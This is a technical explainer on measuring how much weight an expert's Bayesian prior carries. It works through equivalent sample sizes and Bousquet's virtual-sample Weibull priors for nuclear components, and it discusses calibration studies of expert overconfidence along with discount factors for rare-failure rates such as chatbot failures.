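The choice of method matters even more when an expert thinks a quantity is either low or high but probably not in between. Neuenschwander and colleagues give an example of a prior with two equal normal peaks, each worth 25 observations alone. Their measure gives the combined prior a size of 13.7. Morita and colleagues' method gives zero, because the curvature happens to be zero at the mean, halfway between the peaks.

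### Why 10,000 trials can say little about a rare failure

Suppose an expert's prior for the probability of failure per turn is Beta(1, 9999). This prior is wide relative to its mean, even though it counts as 10,000 trials. The mean is 10 failures per 100,000 turns, and the 90% interval runs from 0.5 to 30, so the upper end is about 58 times the lower end. The table shows rates per 100,000 turns for four priors that each count as 10,000 trials.

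| Prior | Equivalent failures | Mean rate | 90% interval | Top divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 9999) | 1 | 10 | 0.5 to 30 | 58 |
| Beta(5, 9995) | 5 | 50 | 20 to 92 | 4.6 |
| Beta(20, 9980) | 20 | 200 | 133 to 279 | 2.1 |
| Beta(100, 9900) | 100 | 1,000 | 842 to 1,169 | 1.4 |

The relative precision depends on the equivalent failures. For a gamma prior, the standard deviation as a fraction of the mean is

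(√a/b) / (a/b) = 1/√a.

The ratio of the standard deviation to the mean doesn't depend on the exposure b. With 1 equivalent failure, the standard deviation equals the mean. With 5 it is 45% of the mean, and with 100 it is 10%. Beta priors for rare failures give almost the same percentages.

Neuenschwander and colleagues' measure doesn't solve this problem, and it can add another. It gives Beta(1, 9999) a size of 1 on the probability scale but 10,000 on the log-odds scale. The 1 is an accident of the formula rather than a count of failures, since Beta(1.01, 9998.99) gets 10,000 on both scales. If a is below 1, the measure doesn't exist on the probability scale. Priors for rare failures often have an a this small, including the half-failure priors that nuclear analysts use. The log-odds scale is the better choice for such priors.

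An analyst should report both the prior's failures and its exposure, for example "1 failure in 10,000 turns". The exposure shows how quickly real traffic will outweigh the prior in the posterior mean, and the number of failures shows how precisely the prior determines the rate. Dividing the failures by the exposure gives the expert's estimate, so a reader can check it.

A single number can be adequate in medicine, where the outcome of interest is often common. The US Food and Drug Administration's January 2026 draft guidance on Bayesian clinical trials recommends measuring a prior's influence, for example as an equivalent number of patients, according to Xtalks' *FDA draft guidance sets expectations for Bayesian methods in clinical trials*. If a quarter of patients respond to a treatment, 40 patients imply about 10 responses, and either number gives a fair idea of the prior's precision. For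 a failure that happens once in 10,000 turns, the number of turns alone gives almost no idea of it.

### When observations come in clusters

The sizes above treat observations as independent. Neuenschwander and colleagues describe a case where they were not, in a trial of the drug secukinumab for ankylosing spondylitis, an inflammatory disease of the spine. Eight earlier trials had given a placebo to 513 patients in total, and the share who improved ranged from 12% to 37%. If every trial had the same underlying response rate, those patients would have counted as 513 observations. Because the rates differed between trials, the prior for the new trial was equivalent to only about 36 to 38 observations. That was still enough for the investigators to assign just 6 patients to the placebo and 24 to the drug.

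Successive AI models are like those trials. A developer may have millions of turns from each earlier model, but each new model has its own failure rate. Suppose the rates of different models have a standard deviation equal to half their mean. For a gamma prior with shape a, the ratio of standard deviation to mean is 1/√a, so a prior for the next model's rate should have a = 4. Its weight is 4 equivalent failures, and more traffic from the old models can't raise it. In practice the weight should be lower, because a developer with only four earlier models is unlikely to know the mean and standard deviation exactly.

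Copies of the same model create a similar problem because they normally share the same weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, so a fault in one copy is a fault in all of them. Running 1,000 copies provides a lot of evidence about that model under the conditions the copies encounter, but not 1,000 independent tests of whether the developer can build models without the fault.

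Repetition within the traffic also reduces the information in a count. Suppose a log contains 40 failures, of which 10 came from ten different users and 30 came from one user who kept sending the same prompt. If failures arrive in independent batches of sizes k₁, k₂ and so on, a rough estimate of the equivalent number of independent failures is

(k₁ + k₂ + …)² / (k₁² + k₂² + …).

If one user experiences 30 failures and ten others experience one each, the effective number of independent failures is 40²/(30² + 10 × 1²) = 1,600/910, or about 1.8. Entering all 40 failures in a gamma prior would give it a relative standard deviation of 16%, but 75% would be closer to the true uncertainty. Counting users who experienced a failure would give 11 nearly independent events, but it would estimate the rate of affected users rather than the rate of failures.

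An expert who has read the log will probably remember 40 failures too, and may forecast with the confidence that 40 failures would justify. The forecast's equivalent sample size would then be too large even if the expert followed Bayes' rule perfectly. Reimherr, Meng and Nicolae (2014) acknowledge in *Being an informed Bayesian* that sample size is generally a poor measure of information when observations depend on one another, as they do in time series.

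### Confidence and correctness

An equivalent sample size measures how confident the expert is, regardless of whether the expert is right. The chatbot expert's prior has an equivalent sample size of 5 failures in 50,000 turns whether the true rate is 10 per 100,000 or 40 per 100,000. An expert who is confident and wrong can leave the analyst worse off than having no expert.

Suppose the true rate is 40 failures per 100,000 turns and the analyst observes 50,000 turns, which contain 20 failures on average. The posterior mean is 25 on average, which is 15 too low, with a variance of 20. Its mean squared error is therefore 15² + 20 = 245. The observed rate alone would have the same error after about 16,000 turns, so using the expert's prior, supposedly worth 50,000 turns, has the same effect on the error as discarding about 34,000 of the real ones. If the true rate were 10, the prior would be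 worth an extra 150,000 turns.

As the analyst observes more turns, the number lost to the prior doesn't shrink, but it becomes a smaller share of the total. With a true rate of 40 and a million turns observed, the analyst loses about 290,000 turns.

Reimherr and colleagues developed a general measure of equivalent sample size, which is the number of extra observations a baseline prior would need to give results as good as those from the expert's prior. This number can be negative. They judge the results by the posterior variance plus the squared distance between the posterior mean and the truth. The posterior variance alone would not be enough, because with normal data of known variance it shrinks by the same amount whether or not the data agree with the prior.

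For normal data, let m be the prior's ordinary size, k the number of real observations and Δ the distance from the prior mean to the truth in prior standard deviations. Their result can be written as

M = 2(m + k)² / [m(1 + Δ²) + 2k] − k,

where M is what the prior is really worth. With m = 4 and k = 20, a prior that is wrong by one standard deviation is worth exactly 4 observations. A prior centred on the truth is worth about 6, while one that is wrong by four standard deviations costs about 9 of the 20 real observations.

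Setting M to zero shows that a prior becomes harmful when Δ² is greater than 3 + 2m/k. With plenty of data, this means an error of more than about 1.7 prior standard deviations. A well-calibrated expert with a normal prior would be that far off about one time in twelve, and an overconfident expert more often, because a prior that is too narrow makes the same error larger in standard deviations.

The method in Wang, Zhang and Yin (2025), *Effective sample size estimation based on concordance between p-value and posterior probability*, needs no baseline prior. It uses a hypothesis test, such as a test of whether a probability is at most 0.7, to find how many observations an analyst would have to add or remove to change the test statistic as much as the prior does. The table shows their simulations for a true probability of 0.7 and beta priors with a + b = 20.

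| Prior mean | Morita and colleagues | Reimherr and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (correct) | 20 | 30.8 | 14.1 |
| 0.5 (wrong) | 20 | −6.0 | −25.2 |

The wrong prior is harmful by both newer methods, but the amount of harm differs because the methods measure different kinds. Wang and colleagues' measure also gives a size of −2.9 to a correct prior with a + b = 1, which is hard to interpret as harm. Weak priors do little harm even when they are wrong. For example, with a + b = 5 and the same wrong mean, all three methods give sizes between 4 and 6.

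Jones, Trangucci and Chen (2020), in *Quantifying Observed Prior Impact*, distinguish the amount of information a prior contains from the effect it has. Their measure of the effect uses the observed data, so the same prior can have very different equivalent sample sizes with different data sets. Arena and colleagues point out that sizes based on observed data can't help an analyst decide how much data to collect. A safety team choosing a prior for a failure it has never observed has the same problem, because it can calculate how confident its experts are but has no failure data to show whether they are right.

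## How did a virtual sample weight expert opinion about nuclear components?

Nuclear companies have to defend their priors to regulators, who want to know how much of an estimate is opinion. *Elicitation of Weibull priors* (Bousquet, 2010) describes a method developed for this purpose at the French electricity company EDF. The decision-makers Bousquet worked with wanted to compare the amount of opinion with the amount of data as a percentage, and they wanted each set of expert answers to allow only one prior.

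Bousquet treats an expert's opinion as a "virtual sample" of m component lifetimes that nobody has observed. The number m is the opinion's equivalent sample size. An earlier report, *A Bayesian analysis of industrial lifetime data with Weibull distributions* (2006), suggests that analysts and experts discuss m directly, because it is one of the few indicators both can understand.

### Imaginary lifetimes

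Bousquet uses the Weibull distribution, a standard model for the lifetimes of parts that age. The chance that a component lasts longer than t is

P(T > t) = exp(−(t/η)^β).

The scale η is the age by which about 63% of components have failed. The shape β determines how the failure rate changes with age, since the rate at age t is proportional to t^(β − 1). With β = 1, the rate is constant and the Weibull distribution becomes the exponential distribution. Doubling the age doubles the rate if β = 2 and multiplies it by 16 if β = 5.

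An ideal expert would give the analyst m independent lifetimes of similar components. The analyst would update the Jeffreys prior with those lifetimes and use the posterior as the prior for the real data. Bousquet credits the basic idea to the statistician Dennis Lindley.

For a known β, the calculation is almost the same as the gamma update for a constant failure rate. The quantity η^(−β) has a Gamma(m, S) distribution, where S is the sum of the imaginary lifetimes, each raised to the power β. Each real failure adds one to m. Every real component adds t^β to S, where t is its age when it failed or, if it was still working, when observation stopped. The size m is therefore a number of equivalent failures, and S is the counterpart of the equivalent exposure.

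Erto and Giorgio (2013), in *A note on using Bayes priors for Weibull distribution*, interpret a similar prior in the same way. They let the user choose its weight according to how uncertain the expert is, whereas Bousquet calculates the weight from the expert's answers.

### The answer that the prior must match exactly

Real experts can't supply a list of lifetimes, so the analyst doesn't know S. Bousquet's method finds S from answers to questions such as "What is the risk that this component will break down before 250 months?" The analyst chooses the age, t, and the expert gives the probability, α.

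*Quelques principes de modélisation bayésienne pour le traitement des incertitudes* (Bousquet, 2014) explains that the expert can also answer in terms of costs. Suppose that replacing a component a month too late costs three times as much as replacing it a month too early. The replacement date with the lowest average cost is then the date by which the component has a 25% chance of having failed. An expert who names a date and a cost ratio has therefore given a quantile without mentioning probability.

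The analyst picks the expert's most trustworthy answer, and the prior has to reproduce it exactly. This is usually an answer near the median. For a known β, averaging the chance of survival over the Gamma(m, S) distribution gives

P(T > t) = (S/(S + t^β))^m.

Setting this equal to 1 − α and solving for S gives

S = t^β / ((1 − α)^(−1/m) − 1).

With this S, the chance of failure before t is α for every value of β. The prior therefore matches the chosen answer however uncertain the analyst is about ageing. Substituting this S also makes the prior for β a gamma distribution with shape m, so the analyst only has to find m and the mean of β.

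### Fitting the other answers

Bousquet had two experts' forecasts of the lifetime of a device in the secondary water circuit of French nuclear plants. Both experts gave a median of 250 months. The 90% interval was 200 to 300 months for the first, a nuclear operator who had a particular component in mind, and 100 to 500 months for the second, a component vendor who considered a variety of operating conditions.

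The operator's answers put 5% of the probability below 200 months, 45% between 200 and 250, 45% between 250 and 300, and 5% above 300. A prior will generally give slightly different probabilities for these ranges. Bousquet measures the mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler loss,

loss = Σ pᵢ · ln(pᵢ/qᵢ),

where pᵢ is the expert's probability for a range and qᵢ is the prior's. The loss is zero if they agree everywhere. If the prior gave 10%, 40%, 40% and 10%, the loss would be about 0.037.

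For each possible m, a computer finds the mean of β that minimizes the loss. The analyst then chooses the m with the smallest minimized loss. If the loss is large for many values of m, the Weibull model probably describes the expert's beliefs poorly.

| | Operator | Vendor | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median (months) | 250 | 250 | – |
| 90% interval (months) | 200 to 300 | 100 to 500 | – |
| Fitted size, m | 3.36 | 2.50 | 5.86 |
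| Mean of β | 16.5 | 4.9 | 8.3 |
| Size relative to ten observed failures | 34% | 25% | 59% |

The pooled size is the sum of the two experts' sizes. Updating with one expert's imaginary lifetimes and then with the other's gives the same result as updating once with the combined list, so both m and S add. This requires the experts to be independent, which Bousquet assumed because the operator and the vendor had such different experience.

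The percentages compare imaginary failures with real ones. Imaginary failures make up 25% of all failures, imaginary and real, for the operator, 20% for the vendor and 37% for the pooled prior.

### Why did the operator receive more weight?

Bousquet calls the operator's larger size logical, because the operator's answers are more informative. But the width of the interval doesn't affect m. With the formula for S substituted, the chance of surviving to age t becomes

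P(T > t) = [1 + ((1 − α)^(−1/m) − 1) · (t/250)^β]^(−m).

Age enters only through (t/250)^β, so a smaller β can exactly offset a wider interval and leave m unchanged. The operator's interval runs from 0.8 to 1.2 times the median. An expert who gave 0.8⁴ to 1.2⁴ times the median, or 102 to 518 months, would receive the same m, with a mean β a quarter as large. The fitted m depends on how lopsided the interval is around the median on a logarithmic scale.

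Even the ranking of the two virtual sample sizes is doubtful, because the same formulas can match all three of the operator's answers exactly with an m just under 2, less than the vendor's 2.50. The published values fit closely but not exactly, putting about 5.7% of the probability below 200 months and 4.4% above 300. The loss changes so little with m that a small numerical error in the search could explain the difference.

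*Bayesian prior elicitation and selection for extreme values* (Bousquet and Keller, 2017) gives an even clearer example, from rainfall in Corsica. An expert gave quartiles of 75, 100 and 150 mm for the wettest day of the year. Bousquet and Keller tried nine virtual sample sizes from 1 to 15, and every one reproduced the quartiles to within two percentage points. The expert's answers were therefore consistent with a prior worth one observation and with a prior worth 15.

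Bousquet also suggests alternatives to using the size m with the smallest loss. An analyst can let a decision-maker impose m, give m its own prior, or cap it at the number of real observations. The cap at least keeps the opinion from outweighing the data.

### The forecasts and the record

The real data came from 18 devices similar to the one the experts had discussed. Ten had failed, at ages from 72.8 to 152.1 months. The other eight were still working when observation stopped, the oldest at 167.2 months.

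The operator gave a 5% chance of failure before 200 months, which implies an average of at most 0.9 failures among the 18 devices, but ten failed. The vendor's forecast implies an average of at most 0.9 failures before 100 months, and there were three. The timing of the failures is weaker evidence. All ten came before the operator's 90% interval starts at 200 months, but no device was observed for that long. A Weibull curve fitted to the record alone has a median of about 130 months and predicts that fewer than 1% of devices would last 200 months.

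The experts may have been right about a slightly different device. But if these devices are a fair comparison, both experts were far too optimistic, and the less accurate forecast received the larger weight. The method could not have prevented this, because the computer fitted m to the pattern of the experts' answers without any record of their accuracy.

The weight of 34% also understates the operator's influence. Suppose β is 4.51, the value that fits the record best. A lifetime of 250 months then adds about 13 times as much to S as one of 141 months, the scale η estimated from the record. The operator's prior contributes 3.36 of the 13.36 failures but about 85% of S. Combining this prior with the data raises the estimate of η from 141 to about 202 months. The vendor's prior, whose weight is supposedly only 25%, raises it to about 193 months.

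In the full analysis β can also change, so the shift isn't exactly the same. Bousquet still found that the experts' optimism strongly influenced the estimated mean time to failure. The pooled prior gave the highest estimates because it combined two optimistic opinions and had the largest virtual sample size. The priors had the opposite effect at very young ages, because they widened the distribution of lifetimes and so slightly raised the predicted chance of an early failure compared with the data alone.

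Bousquet recommends checking for conflict between the prior and the data before relying on the weights. *Diagnostics of prior-data agreement in applied Bayesian analysis* (Bousquet, 2008) offers one such check. In a later lecture, *Expert elicitation and stochastic prior modeling of uncertain inputs* (2017), Bousquet describes m as a convenient way to adjust trust in an expert, as long as the prior doesn't conflict with the data.

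### Implausible ageing

The operator's answers also imply unrealistic ageing. With β = 16.5, the component's failure rate would rise more than 500-fold between 200 and 300 months. According to Erto and Giorgio, every estimate of β in the history of technology falls between 0 and 10. Bousquet judged the vendor's value of 4.9 physically plausible, though still a sign of strong ageing.

The high β follows from the narrow interval. If component lifetimes varied widely, nobody could be 90% sure that a particular component would fail between 200 and 300 months, however well they knew the average. The model can reproduce that interval only if almost all components fail at nearly the same age. Bousquet attributes the narrow interval to reliability experts' tendency to underestimate their own uncertainty.

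Bousquet suggests one remedy, which is to lower the probability assigned to the expert's interval until the prior meets a reasonable condition, such as an even chance that β is below 2. The 2017 lecture also shows a correction table from the French reliability specialists André Lannoy and Henri Procaccia. It changes a stated 5% to 25% and a stated 95% to 75%, so the operator's 90% interval would become a 50% interval.

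Erto and Giorgio instead limit the prior for β to a range that engineers consider plausible, such as 1 to 3 for a part that wears out. That range would have ruled out the operator's implausible ageing, but also the value of 4.51 that best fitted the real failures. A safety team that sets such limits needs to be confident about them, because no amount of data can move the estimate outside them.

Adding sizes has a similar weakness. If the operator and the vendor had both learned from the same two failures, their pooled prior would count those failures twice. Bousquet describes dependent experts as sharing some of their virtual data, but leaves how to combine them to later work. Under the formulas, analysts can also give a doubtful expert a size below 1.

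### The same answers under a simpler model

The virtual sample size, m, also depends on the model. Bousquet considered replacing the vendor's Weibull model with an exponential one. To avoid favouring either model before seeing any data, Bousquet chose the exponential prior whose predictions were closest to those of the vendor's Weibull prior. This raised m from 2.50 to 6.70. With ten observed failures, the same opinion would carry 67% as much weight as the data, instead of 25%.

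The number is larger than Bousquet might have expected, since a simpler model should need fewer observations to convey the same information. But lifetimes vary a great deal under an exponential model even when the rate is known exactly. With a median of 250 months, 90% of them fall between about 18 and 1,080 months, a much wider range than the vendor's interval of 100 to 500. The exponential prior comes closest to the vendor's interval by treating the rate as fairly certain, which requires a larger m. For the operator's even narrower interval, m was above 200, and Bousquet concluded that the exponential model was irrelevant to that opinion.

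A simpler model doesn't always have a larger virtual sample size. For the rainfall data, Bousquet and Keller gave the simplest of their three models a size of 3, and the closest match for each of the other two had a size of 5.

### The exponential case

The exponential model is the most useful version for a safety team that expects incidents to occur at a constant rate, λ. The Jeffreys prior for waiting times is proportional to 1/λ, or Gamma(0, 0). After m imaginary incidents in a total exposure b, it becomes Gamma(m, b). If an expert gives a probability α of at least one incident during an exposure t, Bousquet's formula for S with β = 1 gives

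b = t / ((1 − α)^(−1/m) − 1).

Suppose a member of the safety staff gives an even chance of a first incident within 6 months, and the analyst gives this opinion a size of 2. Then

b = 6/(√2 − 1) ≈ 14.5 months.

The prior is Gamma(2, 14.5), equivalent to 2 incidents in 14.5 months. Its mean rate is about 0.14 incidents per month.

The expert's single answer doesn't determine m. The five priors in the table all give an even chance of an incident within 6 months. The last column shows the posterior mean if the system then has 6 incidents in 12 months, an observed rate of 0.5 per month.

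| Size, m | Exposure, b (months) | Mean rate per month | Chance of no incident in 18 months | Mean rate after 6 incidents in 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 | 32% | 0.46 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.17 | 25% | 0.39 |
| 2 | 14.5 | 0.14 | 20% | 0.30 |
| 5 | 40.4 | 0.12 | 16% | 0.21 |
| 10 | 83.6 | 0.12 | 14% | 0.17 |

After a year, the estimate nearly reaches the observed rate with a size of 0.5 but is still only a third of that rate with a size of 10. To choose between these priors, the analyst could ask an expert for the chance of no incident in 18 months, but sizes of 2 and 10 give answers only a few percentage points apart. Few people can judge a probability that precisely, so the analyst will often have to choose the weight on other grounds.

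Pooling also changes the forecast slightly. If two independent experts each give a 50% chance of an incident within 6 months, and each opinion has a size of 2, the pooled prior is Gamma(4, 29), which implies a 53% chance. The analyst can restore the 50% forecast by keeping the combined size of 4 and raising b to 31.7 months.

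## How accurate are engineers' failure forecasts, and how much weight do they deserve?

An expert's answers often fit very different equivalent sample sizes about equally well, so an analyst needs other evidence to choose a weight. The most useful evidence is how accurate similar forecasts have been. Engineers' intervals usually turn out to be much too narrow. From the size of this error, the analyst can estimate a discount factor, the number by which to divide the expert's equivalent sample size.

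### Forecasting aircraft losses

In 2017 the Australian Department of Defence was revising its forecast of how many aircraft it would lose if it bought a type its forces had never flown. *Improving expert forecasts in reliability* (Hemming, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) describes the exercise and uses the pseudonym "Skua" for the aircraft. Other operators had records of their losses, and the department asked experts to adjust these for Australian conditions. For example, it asked how many Skuas Australia would lose to crew inexperience, given the number that a foreign air force with a fleet of the same size had lost for that reason.

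Because nobody could check these answers for years, Hemming and colleagues mixed in calibration questions about human error, engineering and weather, and scored the experts on 14 of them.

The study followed the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Experts first study the questions and answer privately. They then see how their answers compare with the group's, discuss the differences with a facilitator, and privately answer again. The analyst averages the results, and the experts never have to agree. In SHELF, another widely used protocol, the group must instead agree on what an impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion, as Hicks, Colson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation of Prior Information for Use in Acceptance Sampling*.

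For each IDEA question, experts give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best estimate, and their confidence, from 50% to 100%, that the range contains the truth. The analysts then widen or narrow each range to make it a 90% interval. Hicks and colleagues use the same wording to ask about the share of faulty items in a factory's output, so this wording can also work for failure rates.

Of 113 people invited, 20 completed both rounds. Eleven of them had seen or already knew the source of at least one calibration answer, in some cases because they misread the instructions and followed links they were supposed to avoid. That left nine experts for scoring.

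Before the discussion, the median expert's 90% intervals contained the truth for only 5 of the 14 questions (36%, with a 95% confidence interval of 29% to 71%). When the analysts averaged all nine experts' distributions with equal weight, the group's intervals contained the truth for 13 questions (93%). This was the highest possible score, because an adjustment to one question had put its answer just outside everyone's interval. The group's intervals were about twice as wide as the typical expert's.

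Discussion helped individuals more than the group. Eight of the nine experts improved, typically by two or three hits out of 14, but six still failed a basic test of accuracy. The group's hit rate stayed at 93%.

Hemming and colleagues found no overall link between accuracy and either years of experience or self-rated expertise, but they had these details for only eight experts, so they could have detected only a very strong link. *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (2008) offers a possible explanation. In its experiments, experts' intervals were centred closer to the truth than novices' but were also narrower, so they contained the truth no more often. An experienced engineer may therefore give a more accurate best estimate but an interval that is no more trustworthy.

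### Scoring experts with the Classical Model

The Classical Model, developed by Roger Cooke, uses calibration questions to decide how much weight each expert should get. Experts give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for every quantity. These divide the possible answers into four ranges, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. If sᵢ is the share of true answers that actually fall in range i, and pᵢ is the expected share, the mismatch over N questions is

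D = 2N · Σ sᵢ · ln(sᵢ/pᵢ).

The sum is the Kullback-Leibler measure that Bousquet used to fit priors. The expert's statistical accuracy is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least as large as D, which the model approximates with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. If one of ten true answers falls below the expert's 5th percentile, four fall in each of the two middle ranges and one falls above the 95th percentile, D is about 0.89 and the statistical accuracy is 0.83. In the Skua study, the median expert scored 0.00002 before the discussion, and the equally weighted group scored 0.53.

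An expert could score well by giving uselessly cautious answers such as "between 1 and 60 losses, with a median of 20", so the model also measures information. This is

Σ pᵢ · ln(pᵢ/rᵢ),

where rᵢ is the share of the background range that range i takes up. The background range covers all the experts' answers, plus a margin of 10% at each end. Hemming and colleagues give an example in which the truth is 30. An expert with percentiles of 2, 12 and 34 has an information score of 0.38, while one with percentiles of 20, 22 and 23 has a score of 2.39 but misses the truth.

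Each expert's weight is proportional to their statistical accuracy times their information, and experts whose accuracy falls below a cut-off get no weight. Accuracy usually affects the weight much more than information does. In the first Skua round, information varied between experts by a factor of about two, but accuracy varied by a factor of about three million. One expert would have received 74% of the total weight and two others nearly all the rest.

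These weights were also unstable. After the discussion, the same formula would have given the expert who had been leading only about 17% of the weight, because two others had moved ahead. With 14 questions, a few extra hits can change an accuracy score by orders of magnitude.

Performance weighting narrowed the group's first-round intervals by 8% to 18% of the full range of answers, without changing the 93% hit rate. But Hemming and colleagues tested the weights on the same questions used to set them, which favours performance weighting. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) split the calibration questions in each of 33 studies, using 80% to set the weights and the rest to test them. Performance weights had a better combined score than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies.

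*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the test to 49 studies, and performance weights outperformed equal weights in 42. The advantage came from narrower intervals. But equal weights had higher average statistical accuracy on the test questions, at 0.54 compared with 0.43 for performance weights. A safety team that cares more about avoiding surprises than about narrow intervals might reasonably choose equal weights.

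### Is overconfidence normal?

The Skua study is small, but a much larger collection also shows overconfidence. Lin and Bier (2008), in *A study of expert overconfidence*, analysed about 5,000 intervals that Cooke and others had gathered from working experts, and found that overconfidence differed significantly between studies, experts and questions. Lin and Wang (2009), in *Expert Overconfidence in Probability Interval Estimations*, measured overconfidence in 4,562 intervals from the same collection, given by 203 experts in 27 panels. On average, the intervals were 54% as wide as the experts' errors justified. If the errors were normally distributed, intervals of that width would contain the truth about 63% of the time.

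Panel averages ranged from 15% to 104% of the right width. Panels forecasting office rents, option prices and building temperatures came fairly close. People who work with rents and prices regularly see the outcomes, which may have helped, but Lin and Wang could not test this because they had no measure of feedback.

The two papers disagree about how much an analyst can gain by identifying the better experts. Lin and Bier recorded only whether each interval contained the truth, and concluded that experts differ enough to justify different weights. Lin and Wang measured how far off each answer was, and found that differences between experts explained only about 13% of the variation within panels, while chance variation in the outcomes explained most of it. Lin and Wang suspect that calibration questions may be of limited use for choosing experts.

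Cooke and colleagues tested whether luck could explain the differences between experts by randomly reassigning the answers within each panel 1,000 times. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average accuracy was higher than in 95% of the shuffled versions. Luck alone would produce two or three such studies, so some experts are better than others. But Lin and Wang's result suggests that any single answer is weak evidence of who the better experts are, so an analyst needs many calibration questions to find them. About three quarters of the 530 experts in Cooke and colleagues' studies failed the test of statistical accuracy at the 5% level.

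In a 1970s study by Hynes and Vanmarcke, seven leading geotechnical engineers predicted how high an embankment could be built before its clay foundation failed. Each engineer also gave a range that they thought had a 50% chance of containing the answer, and all seven ranges missed it. If the engineers had been well calibrated and their errors independent, this would happen less than 1% of the time. However, all seven were predicting the same failure, so if the embankment was unusual, they could all have been wrong for the same reason.

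### Forecasts that were not overconfident

*Predicting the Validity of Expert Judgments* (Brito and Dawson, 2020) reports a more favourable result. It compares expert forecasts with the record of 20 missions by two identical robotic submarines. Before these missions, five experts had agreed on the probability that engineers could fix each known fault.

The published data cover 45 faults. The experts gave 30 of them at least a 60% chance of being fixed, and none of these came back, although the stated probabilities implied about three failed fixes. They gave the other 15 a chance of 50% or less, and five of those came back, although the probabilities implied about nine or ten failed fixes. The experts were good at telling easy faults from hard ones. They may have been slightly too pessimistic, but a fault can survive a failed fix without reappearing in 20 missions. Brito and Dawson also cite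 an earlier study in which experts were too optimistic about fixes.

The engineers had made no fix for three of the five faults that came back. Brito and Dawson concluded that an analyst should also consider how much effort went into each fix, but effort is bound to predict success if some of the fixes counted as taking almost no effort were never made. An expert who forecasts the failure rate of a repaired system needs to know whether the repair is certain to be made.

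In *Reducing Over-Conservative Expert Failure Rate Estimates in the Presence of Limited Data*, Ferregut, Campos and Kreinovich say that aerospace experts' estimates of failure rates are usually much higher than the observed rates, but they don't present data to show it. Their solution is still useful because it shows how a biased expert can deserve a lot of weight.

They assume that the true rate of each component equals the expert's estimate times a ratio, and that these ratios are normally distributed with mean k and standard deviation σ. The analyst estimates k and σ from several components with at least a few failures each. For a component with n observed failures and a ratio near k, the relative standard deviation of the improved estimate is then about

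1/√(n + k²/σ²).

A failure rate estimated from n observed failures has a relative standard error of about 1/√n. If the ratio of the true rate to the expert's estimate has mean k and standard deviation σ, the corrected estimate has a relative error of σ/k, so it is worth k²/σ² failures. With k = 0.3 and σ = 0.15, the expert's estimates are more than three times too high on average, but each is worth 0.3²/0.15² = 4 failures after correction. If σ were 0.3, each would be worth only one. The weight depends on how consistent the expert's errors are, and the expert's stated confidence doesn't enter the calculation.

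### A discount factor for overconfidence

Most analysts won't have a record of their expert's past errors on similar components, but they can use the hit rates from other studies to discount the expert's stated confidence.

Let s be the standard deviation that the expert's interval implies for the logarithm of the failure rate. A 90% interval then extends 1.645s on either side of the centre. Suppose the expert's actual errors on the log scale are normal, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The interval contains the truth with probability

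hit rate = 2Φ(1.645 · s/σ) − 1,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a hit rate of 36%, Φ has to equal 0.68, which means that 1.645 · s/σ = 0.468. The true spread is therefore σ/s = 1.645/0.468, or about 3.5 times the stated one.

Unless a is small, the standard deviation s of the log rate is roughly equal to the gamma prior's relative standard deviation, 1/√a, so a is roughly 1/s². Replacing s with 3.5s divides a by 3.5², or about 12. The analyst also divides the equivalent exposure b by the same factor to keep the mean rate unchanged.

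| Hit rate of 90% intervals | True spread divided by stated spread | Discount factor | Where the hit rate comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.0 | 1 | perfect calibration |
| 71% | 1.6 | 2.4 | upper limit for the median Skua expert |
| 63% | 1.9 | 3.4 | implied by Lin and Wang's average |
| 50% | 2.4 | 5.9 | illustration |
| 36% | 3.5 | 12 | median Skua expert |
| 29% | 4.4 | 20 | lower limit for the median Skua expert |

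The chatbot expert's prior of 5 failures in 50,000 turns would become about 0.42 failures in 4,200 turns, close to the half-failure prior that nuclear analysts use when they have only a best guess. If the true rate is 40 per 100,000 turns and the next 50,000 turns contain 20 failures, the posterior mean is about 38 per 100,000 with the reduced prior, compared with 25 with the original.

Based on the table, a factor between 3 and 12 seems a reasonable starting point for an individual engineer with no track record. The factor of 12 depends heavily on one study with nine experts and 14 questions, and some of the overconfidence measured in that study may come from how the analysts converted the experts' answers. To turn a 60% range into a 90% interval, they widened it in proportion to the stated confidence, making it 1.5 times as wide. For a normal distribution, it should become almost twice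 as wide. If a perfectly calibrated expert had always given 60% ranges, the converted intervals would therefore have contained the true value about 79% of the time instead of 90%.

### Where the discount goes wrong

The rule for dividing a is inaccurate when the result is less than about one failure. Widening the log-scale spread of a gamma prior with a = 5 by exactly 3.5 times requires dividing a by about 7, to 0.7, instead of by 12. Dividing both a and b also lowers the median, though it preserves the mean. For the chatbot expert, the median rate falls from 9.3 to 3.8 per 100,000 turns, because most of the extra uncertainty goes to very low rates. It would be odd to conclude that a system is probably safer because its expert is overconfident. A safety team could keep the median at 9.3 by using 0.42 failures in about 1,700 turns, which raises the mean to about 25.

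The order of the calculation matters if the expert forecasts a count. For example, a forecast of 5 failures in 100,000 turns with a standard deviation of 2.5 gives a prior worth 20 equivalent failures, and dividing by 12 leaves 1.7. If the analyst instead widens the forecast to a standard deviation of 8.8 before deriving the prior, the result is 0.35 equivalent failures. Widening the forecast first is easier to defend, since the hit rates come from forecasts of quantities that were later observed.

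The derivation also assumes that experts are right on average and err equally in both directions. *Debiasing Expert Overconfidence* by Clemen and Lichtendahl (2002) shows how wrong this assumption can be. They used seven experts' forecasts of how many objects would enter orbit each year to estimate separate corrections for the median, the lower half of the interval and the upper half. For a new expert from the same field, the typical corrections multiplied the median by 0.79, the distance below the median by 1.83 and the distance above it by 5.07. A forecast with percentiles of 400, 450 and 500 became 38, 417 and 1,202. A single discount factor would have made the upper end too low or the lower half too wide.

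Bias also lowers the hit rate. The two French experts who overestimated the lifetime of a nuclear plant component would have missed less often with wider intervals, but shifting their forecasts would have been better. If we use a discount factor based on hit rates, we treat every miss as a sign that the interval was too narrow.

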